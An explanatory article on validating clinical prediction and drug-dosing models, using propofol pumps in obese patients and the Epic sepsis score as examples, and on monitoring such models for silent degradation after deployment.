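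The third document, the M15 guideline, concerns medicines. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for drug regulators, adopted it in January 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA has also issued it as final guidance. M15 borrows from V&V 40 but also covers machine learning. Developers rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high and justify each rating. They must also consider alternatives to their key assumptions, including the model's structure. M15 applies to evidence for developing and approving drugs, so the maker of a bedside pump would mainly follow the device rules.

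### Verification, validation and applicability

Verification checks that the software solves the intended equations correctly, and it can be done without patients. Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements that were not used to build it. Applicability is how well the validation evidence covers the intended use.

Propofol pumps have had problems with verification, validation and applicability. The software error in Lausanne was a failure of verification, and the Marsh model with a reduced input weight failed validation in obese patients. The Schnider model had a problem with applicability, because tests on people like the original volunteers would reveal little about much heavier patients.

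Judging applicability usually involves an assumption about how a model's error grows. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that V&V 40 suits models whose structural error stays small over a wide range of inputs and then increases smoothly. For these models, a prediction slightly outside the tested range should be only slightly worse. A model of an elastic material, for example, has little error until the stress is high enough to deform the material permanently.

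Viceconti and colleagues see little basis for this assumption in "grey-box" models, which explain only part of a process mechanistically and fit the rest to data. They provisionally recommend never trusting such a model outside the range of inputs over which it has been validated. Many drug models arguably belong in this group, because their compartments have a basis in physiology but the rule that links clearance to body weight is often just a fitted curve.

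### May a model built on normal-weight adults set doses at a BMI of 45?

Suppose a company has a propofol model built on adults with a BMI of 18.5 to 25 and wants its pump to accept patients with a BMI of 45. For people 170 cm tall, the data cover weights of about 54 to 72 kg, but a patient of that height with a BMI of 45 weighs 130 kg.

The company first needs a precise question, such as whether the pump keeps measured propofol levels within 30% of the target for three hours in adults with a BMI of 40 to 50. "Is the pump safe in obesity?" is too broad. The context of use would state that the model alone calculates the infusion rate from age, sex, height and weight, and that the anaesthetist can watch blood pressure and brain activity but has no measured drug levels.

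The anaesthetist can change the target, so the company might rate the model's influence as medium. The consequence of a wrong decision is probably high, since too much propofol can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure and too little can let a patient wake during surgery. Under M15, the higher rating may determine the overall risk when the two differ. The risk would be lower if the company wanted the model only for starting doses in a small study with frequent blood tests, because the tests would soon reveal an error.

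For verification, the company would compare the pump with an independent program at many weights, including 130 kg. The Lausanne fault appeared only above a BMI of 30, so a check at normal weights would have missed it. The company would also shorten the software's time steps to see whether the calculated dose changes.

Suppose the model predicts drug levels well in 200 new adults of normal weight. This is real validation, but it provides almost no evidence about the intended patients. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which concerns tuberculosis treatment, set only a medium goal for applicability because the validation data came from one vaccine and one trial and so partly overlapped with the intended use. In this example, the adults tested and the intended patients do not overlap in body size.

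The table gives the clearance of men 170 cm tall under three rules that agree at 65 kg. The last rule uses the fat-free mass formula from Cortínez and colleagues' propofol study.

| Clearance is proportional to | 54 kg | 65 kg | 72 kg | 130 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 1.25 L/min | 1.50 L/min | 1.66 L/min | 3.00 L/min |
| Total weight to the power of 3/4 | 1.31 L/min | 1.50 L/min | 1.62 L/min | 2.52 L/min |
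| Fat-free mass | 1.34 L/min | 1.50 L/min | 1.59 L/min | 2.11 L/min |

Within the range of the data, the three rules differ by less than 8%, which ordinary variation between patients could easily hide. At 130 kg and a target of 4 mg/L, they give long-run infusion rates of 720, 605 and 507 mg per hour.

Experience with other drugs does not settle which rule is right. *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs* describes a model of the painkiller remifentanil based on 229 people with BMIs from 16.1 to 73.7. Its developers and Eleveld's group independently chose similar structures that use fat-free mass. But *Dosing Strategies for High-Alert Medications in Obese Pediatric Patients* reports that total weight, with an exponent of 0.8, predicted propofol clearance better than lean weight did in severely obese children and adolescents.

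The answer to the company's question, based on the normal-weight data alone, is therefore no. The company needs blood samples from patients with a BMI near 45. If clearance varies between such patients by 30%, the average from 25 of them has a standard error of about 6%. That is probably precise enough to distinguish neighbouring rules in the table, which differ by 16% at 130 kg. Sampling should continue for the full three hours to catch errors in clearance. The analysts who make the predictions should not see the measurements first. RegDesk, a regulatory information company, includes this precaution in its summary of the FDA guidance.

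Twenty-five patients can show whether the average is right but would probably not include a rare patient for whom the model fails badly. If the company cannot collect the samples, V&V 40 allows it to change the context of use, for example by setting a lower BMI limit.

### Tests that leave the data on purpose

Developers often test a model on a randomly chosen part of their data, which measures how well it predicts for new patients similar to those used to fit it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 adults, 20 of whom have a BMI above 40. If a fifth of the adults go into the test set, it will contain about four of these patients, too few to affect the average error much. The other 16 or so help to fit the model, so the test does not show how well it would predict for such patients if it had been fitted without any. Randomly splitting the measurements instead of the patients makes the test even easier,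 because samples from the same person can end up in both the fitting and test sets.

A direct test of extrapolation holds out a whole region of the data:

- **Patients:** fit the model to people with a BMI below 30, then predict drug levels at 30 to 35, 35 to 40 and above 40. If the error grows from one band to the next, predictions for still heavier patients are doubtful.
- **Doses:** fit the model to the lower doses and predict the highest. This can expose saturable elimination.
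- **Time:** fit the model to the first hour and predict the third. This can expose errors that appear late, as the Marsh model's did in obese patients.

Parvinian and colleagues describe a model of the anaesthetic gas isoflurane that needed testing on data held out from fitting. Its developers fitted it to selected portions of patients' records and showed the result for one patient. The model did not appear to follow the measurements outside those portions. Developers can also hold out patterns of treatment, because a model built from data on one fixed blood loss followed by a constant infusion of fluid may not predict the response to other patterns.

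The company can also fit several model structures and keep those that match the data about equally well. If these models recommend similar doses for the intended patient, the choice between them matters less, although they may share a wrong assumption. If they disagree, as in the table, the company can use the disagreement to identify which patients would be most informative to study.

Held-out tests have limits too. Success at a BMI of 35 does not show that a model will succeed at 45. If developers choose a structure because it did best on the held-out group, they need another group for an independent test. M15 encourages external validation and says it can be essential, but an independent group of patients from another hospital may still have the same range of weights as the original group.

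### Updating a model within agreed limits

A company that wants to refit its model as new records arrive can describe the future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator reviews together with the original product. The company can then make the updates the plan covers without a new marketing application, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

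FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current US rules for AI-enabled software. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

For vancomycin software, a plan might let the company re-estimate clearance and volume every year while keeping the equations fixed. It could require the company to test each new version on the same set of patients and reject any version that predicts less accurately. The plan also needs separate error limits for groups such as the heaviest patients. Like the retrained networks in Göring and colleagues' experiments, a model refitted to a year of mostly normal-weight patients could get worse for the heaviest ones while its average error fell. Extending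 the software to a BMI of 45 would be hard to treat as a routine update, because the agreed tests might include nobody that heavy.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has tried to align national rules on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Its draft overlapped awkwardly with the FDA's separate policies, according to *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* (McCarty, 2025). The consultation drew 143 comments from 10 stakeholders, including suggestions to apply the plans more widely (IMDRF, 2026). The final version, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (IMDRF, 2026), offers principles for regulators to consider when they write their own rules (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

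### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that these frameworks leave too much to judgement. *In silico medical device testing*, which applied V&V 40 to spinal implants, found that choosing the tests and judging their rigour involved interpretation. FDA staff conceded at the webinar that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes" and that V&V 40 does not turn credibility into a number. No single threshold would suit both a knee implant and an infusion pump. The staff recommend that companies submit their plans for feedback before testing, which lets reviewers challenge a weak argument early. But the company proposes its own risk rating, and in the propofol example, lowering the rating from high to medium could reduce the number of obese patients it has to study.

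A written justification would still improve on much past practice. Parvinian and colleagues reviewed models used to develop automatic devices for anaesthesia, ventilation and blood pressure, and found no clear link between a model's use and the rigour of its evidence. Many of the anaesthesia studies simply relied on previously published drug models. The FDA also said it issued its guidance partly because submissions often lacked a clear rationale. The review is from 2019, so it cannot show whether the frameworks have since helped.

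V&V 40 has also been criticized for its origins in engineering. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* notes that it assumes a single source of validation data and uses language suited to bench tests. The FDA's eight kinds of evidence largely answer this criticism. But according to RAPS, the research consortium In Silico World wanted the draft guidance to explain more clearly where it differed from V&V 40.

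Learned models are harder to judge. FDA staff advise companies to assess the mechanistic and learned parts of a hybrid model separately as far as possible, and hope to issue more specific guidance. Separate assessment can miss cases where the learned part models effects that the equations are meant to describe, so companies also have to test the complete model outside its training data.

According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the FDA has proposed a seven-step framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. It is again based on the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. *Resources*, an FDA scientist's personal list of documents on medical modelling, still describes the framework as a draft. *The computational model lifecycle* reports that the EU has no harmonised standard for showing that a model can credibly predict a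 device's safety and effectiveness.

Even a careful assessment can test a model for the wrong use. Viceconti and colleagues describe a hip implant model that passes its tests although its developers have misjudged patients' bone density or how many steps they take in a year. A company could also validate a pump up to a BMI of 40 and then sell it to a hospital that specialises in weight-loss surgery, whose patients may exceed that limit. The company needs information about the patients who actually receive the treatment to find this mismatch, and it may not have that information until the pump is on sale.

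## Detecting silent degradation after deployment

A model can pass every test before sale and degrade silently afterwards, because patients, drugs and hospital practice keep changing. Vancomycin software that has degraded, for example, still recommends ordinary doses such as 1,000 or 1,250 mg, so a wrong dose is hard to notice. The outcome that would expose the mistake often arrives late or not at all. Nobody can score a prediction of death within two weeks until those weeks have passed. If an infection lingers because the dose was slightly too low, doctors can find many other explanations.

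A model may degrade because the patients change, as when a hospital opens a unit for weight-loss surgery, or because doctors start prescribing a drug that slows the removal of another. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, names new treatment guidelines and replaced laboratory equipment as other causes. Software can also be at fault, as in the Lausanne pumps that calculated with the wrong weight.

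### Tests for changed inputs

The earliest warning can come from the model's inputs, such as age, weight and blood tests, because the hospital has them immediately. Monitoring software compares recent patients with a reference group from the period when developers built the model.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Testing 91 inputs one at a time would produce many false alarms, so the team ran each patient through a network trained on the reference group and compared only the network's outputs. The comparison used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

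MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If nothing has changed, patients resemble those in the other group as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. The team repeated the test every day on patients from the most recent 14 days.

The shift test raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, but it did when doctors at another hospital changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After those changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than one who does not, so random guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief change. The test found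 no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. That is hard to believe. The maximum AUROC is 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or lower, which is close to guessing.

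Input monitoring has also worked in a system in daily use. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronic patients nurses should follow up first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The effect on the predictions would have been small. After 18 months, about 1% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than one percentage point.

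The Clalit case shows why an input alarm is hard to interpret. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, notes that a large shift in the inputs can be harmless. It also cites work in which analysts mistook a change in the kind of patients for a change in how common the disease was, and their correction made the predicted risks less accurate.

The opposite failure, in which predictions become wrong while the inputs look unchanged, is more dangerous for dosing. If doctors start prescribing a second drug that halves the clearance of the one being dosed, the patients' age, weight and kidney function can all look the same as before. A test of those inputs will not detect the change, although the predicted levels will be wrong for every patient taking both drugs.

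### Calibration and forecast errors

The hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes to find that kind of change. For a risk score, the usual comparison is a calibration check. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. For 200 such patients, the expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If their true risk has risen to 30%, about 60 will have the outcome, which would rarely happen by chance if the risk were still 20%. With only 20 patients, the expected numbers would be 4 and 6, and chance could easily explain the difference.

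A dynamical model allows a faster check because it predicts the next measurement. If the software forecasts a vancomycin level of 15 mg/L for tomorrow morning and the laboratory measures 21 mg/L, the hospital knows the next day, from a single patient, that the level was 40% above the forecast. It can record this error at every blood test, but the software has to make each forecast before it receives the measured level.

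The average error may stay at zero even when predictions get worse, for example if half the patients now clear the drug faster and the other half more slowly. The hospital can therefore also count how many measured drug levels fall within the model's 90% prediction interval. If the model still fits, about 90 of 100 independent levels should fall inside it, with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 80 would be a clear warning.

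Patients who are measured may also differ from the rest. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests when they suspect a problem. If they start doing this more often, the measured errors will grow even though the model is as good as before.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A single large error proves little, because drug levels vary a great deal between patients. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors in the same direction until they amount to strong evidence. Each forecast error is first converted into z, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the usual average. The chart then updates two sums:

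H = max(0, previous H + z − 0.5)

L = max(0, previous L − z − 0.5)

H grows when measured levels are persistently higher than predicted, and L grows when they are persistently lower. The allowance of 0.5 pulls both sums back towards zero while the model is accurate. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 5.

In the example below, each patient contributes one vancomycin forecast. The forecast errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 25%. After the fourth patient, a change in practice raises the true average error to about 25%, a shift of one standard deviation.

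| Patient | Forecast error | z | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −20% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | +30% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −5% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | +40% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | +15% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | +50% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 9 | +35% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | +20% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 11 | +45% | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 12 | +5% | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 13 | +30% | 1.2 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the ninth patient after the change, although no single error exceeds two standard deviations. This delay is typical, because after a shift of one standard deviation H rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per patient and takes about ten patients to reach 5. For a chart with these properties, the statistics software company JMP gives an average of 10.4 observations to detect the shift, and one false alarm every 465 observations when nothing has changed. A simpler chart that reacts only to single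 errors beyond three standard deviations would need about 44 observations to detect the same shift.

The allowance is half the size of the shift that the chart should find. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, derives this from a test that compares how likely the data are with and without a shift. If errors follow a bell curve, dividing the likelihood of an error z after a shift of δ by its likelihood before the shift, then taking the logarithm, gives δ(z − δ/2). Summing z − δ/2 therefore accumulates evidence for the shift, and for δ = 1 each term is z − 0.5. With a threshold of 5, the chart takes about 38 observations on average to find a shift of half a standard deviation, which is longer than it takes to find a full standard deviation. Lowering the threshold to 4 lets it find a shift of a full standard deviation in about 8 observations, but false alarms then occur about every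 168 observations.

The time needed to detect the shift depends on how often new patients are checked. A hospital that checks five new vancomycin patients a day would find the shift in about two days and have a false alarm every three months. A clinic that checks two a week would need five weeks and have a false alarm about every four and a half years.

The figures assume that the errors are independent and that the hospital knows their usual average and spread. Errors from the same patient are not independent, because someone who clears the drug slowly will have high levels every time. Using only each patient's first forecast avoids this problem. The problem is harder to avoid when monitoring one person with a glucose sensor. Ten readings take only 50 minutes, but even independent errors would cause a false alarm about every 39 hours. Successive errors are so similar that there would probably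 be many more false alarms.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose a score correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 20 develop the complication. The score now seems to overstate the risk twofold. The next 100 patients are sicker, with an 80% risk without treatment, but the score still gives them 40%. With the same treatment, 40 develop the complication, so the score looks well calibrated although it now gives half the true untreated risk.

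An obvious remedy is to check the score only in patients who received no extra treatment. But these are mostly people whom the score or the doctor considered low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the check is still valid if it compares patients with the same predicted risk and if one of two assumptions holds:

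- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat has nothing to do with what would have happened without treatment. The check can also take other recorded information into account.
- Doctors do select patients using information the records lack, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

The second assumption is easier to meet. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but only 25% of the untreated ones develop the complication, because doctors recognise and treat the sicker ones. If the rate among the untreated rises to 35% and the five-point gap has not changed, the risk for the whole group must have risen to 40%. The calculation fails if doctors have meanwhile changed how they select patients for treatment. In a simulation where that change happened just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30%.

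Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the detection of its deterioration. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because hardly any of these patients went untreated.

They then applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, using past records from a San Francisco hospital and accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The chart's cumulative sum had started to rise in May, so the alarm came about half a year after the problem probably began. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, but the chart could not show which change was responsible.

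Monitoring of a version of the model retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm. However, that monitoring began only in October 2020, after the shift, so the two charts cover different periods. In simulations, retraining also delayed alarms, because it reversed part of the degradation before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger them.

Another correction weights the untreated patients. If a quarter of patients with a certain profile go untreated, each untreated patient counts four times. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that this is impossible when a fixed rule decides who gets treated. If everyone above a threshold receives treatment, there are no untreated patients above it to count.

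The hospital could pause the treatment for a while, which would give an unbiased answer but is often impractical and can be unethical. If it runs a randomised trial of the treatment, the control group provides the same information. Chen and colleagues developed a way to use the treated group as well, by reweighting it to resemble untreated patients. Using both groups picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone, but it requires good estimates of each patient's untreated risk and of the treatment's effect.

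*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses a related method. It estimates when treated patients would have had the event without treatment and scores the model against those times. An error in the assumed effect of treatment would look like an error in the model. *Just Trial Once* (2025) tries to apply one trial's result to later versions of a model, so that each update does not need its own trial. It assumes, among other things, that a more accurate model never makes outcomes worse if the treatment decision stays the same.

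Models that predict drug levels avoid much of this difficulty because the dose is one of their inputs. If a doctor sees a high forecast and halves the dose, the software can recalculate the forecast for the new dose and compare it with the measured level. But this only tests the model on doses patients receive. A glucose model that wrongly treats insulin as raising glucose can still forecast well as long as patients keep taking insulin with meals, so a chart of its forecast errors would not reveal the mistake.

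### The Epic sepsis score

The best-documented case of a deployed model under scrutiny is the sepsis model that the US software company Epic Systems released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It does not simulate treatment, so it cannot predict what an antibiotic or a different dose would do.

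In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. At the alert threshold the study used, the score missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one reason for the gap is that Epic defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. A score can do well on that definition by flagging cases doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team ignored scores from after that point.

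The score was therefore probably inaccurate from the start, and hospitals had used it for years without noticing. The pandemic then caused a real shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 patient with the third week after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Still, a hospital can count alerts every day without waiting for outcomes, and a chart of that count would have shown the change.

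Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Its results are better:

| Patients | Version | Encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Four US health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Four US health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

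The rows use different definitions of sepsis, so only the middle two are directly comparable. Both come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could work badly. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

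Feedback could have inflated the results, because that study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt both orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this at Mass General Brigham by running the score without showing it to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 with the same general definition, so feedback is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a common early sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

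Dutta and colleagues also checked accuracy weekly and found no drift, though the study lasted less than six months. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Duties after sale

US law requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may cause no such event that anyone recognises. In January 2025 the FDA said in draft guidance that makers of AI-enabled devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance is still a draft and would not be binding even if finalised. The FDA's agenda places the final version on its "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources allow, and MedTech Dive reports that the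 agency still plans to issue it. The FDA has also asked the public which measures and data sources such monitoring should use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

A company with an approved change-control plan has somewhat firmer duties. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such a plan includes performance requirements for the changes it covers. Those requirements don't imply that anyone has to monitor a model that never changes.

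EU law goes further. The Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to collect and analyse data on their devices throughout their lifetime. The AI Act adds a duty to monitor the performance of high-risk AI systems, but this duty is not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, likewise says the act will take full effect in 2028. A pump that only solves fixed drug equations may not count as AI, in which case only the device rules would apply.

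Monitoring seems rare in practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It describes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic. Hospitals may monitor tools whose makers have no plan, so the 9% figure doesn't measure how many tools are monitored. But hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor them, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, calls for more.

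### What to do after an alarm

The cause of an alarm is not obvious from the alarm itself, and the wrong response can make things worse. Suppose a new laboratory method reads vancomycin levels 25% too high. The forecast errors shift upwards, as they would if patients had begun to clear the drug more slowly. If the hospital refits the model to its recent records, the estimated clearance and the recommended doses both fall by a fifth, and every patient receives too little. The hospital should check the laboratory, the software version and the dosing records before anyone changes the model. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend a dedicated team to look for the cause.

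In the meantime, the software needs a safe way to continue or stop. The mildest response is to reject inputs for which the model is unreliable. For example, the second version of the sepsis score withholds scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because early scores without one proved too variable. In the four health systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the definition during that hour without a blood count, so the model gave no usable score beforehand.

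A dosing model's software could reject patients whose weight or kidney function lies outside the tested range. Limits on single values are not enough, because an 85-year-old who weighs 130 kg may be within the limits for both age and weight even though the data contain no similar patient. Limits also cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as the new drug that halves clearance.

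If the problem affects many patients, the software can fall back to a simpler model. A hospital might return to its standard vancomycin dosing table, and an automated insulin pump can return to the patient's preset background rate. The fallback should not share the suspected fault, such as a wrong weight or faulty laboratory values, and it needs to be tested in advance on the patients who would depend on it. The four health systems kept the old sepsis score running in the background after switching to the new one, which let them compare the two on the same patients.

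The last option is to hand the decision to a clinician. This was simple for the sepsis score, because doctors and nurses could still recognise sepsis in their usual ways when the alerts were paused. But stopping a propofol pump mid-operation could let the patient wake up. A safer design would sound an alarm and show the anaesthetist the doses given so far, so that they can set the rate by hand. Meanwhile, it would keep the current infusion rate, but only for a short time because the propofol level would slowly rise.
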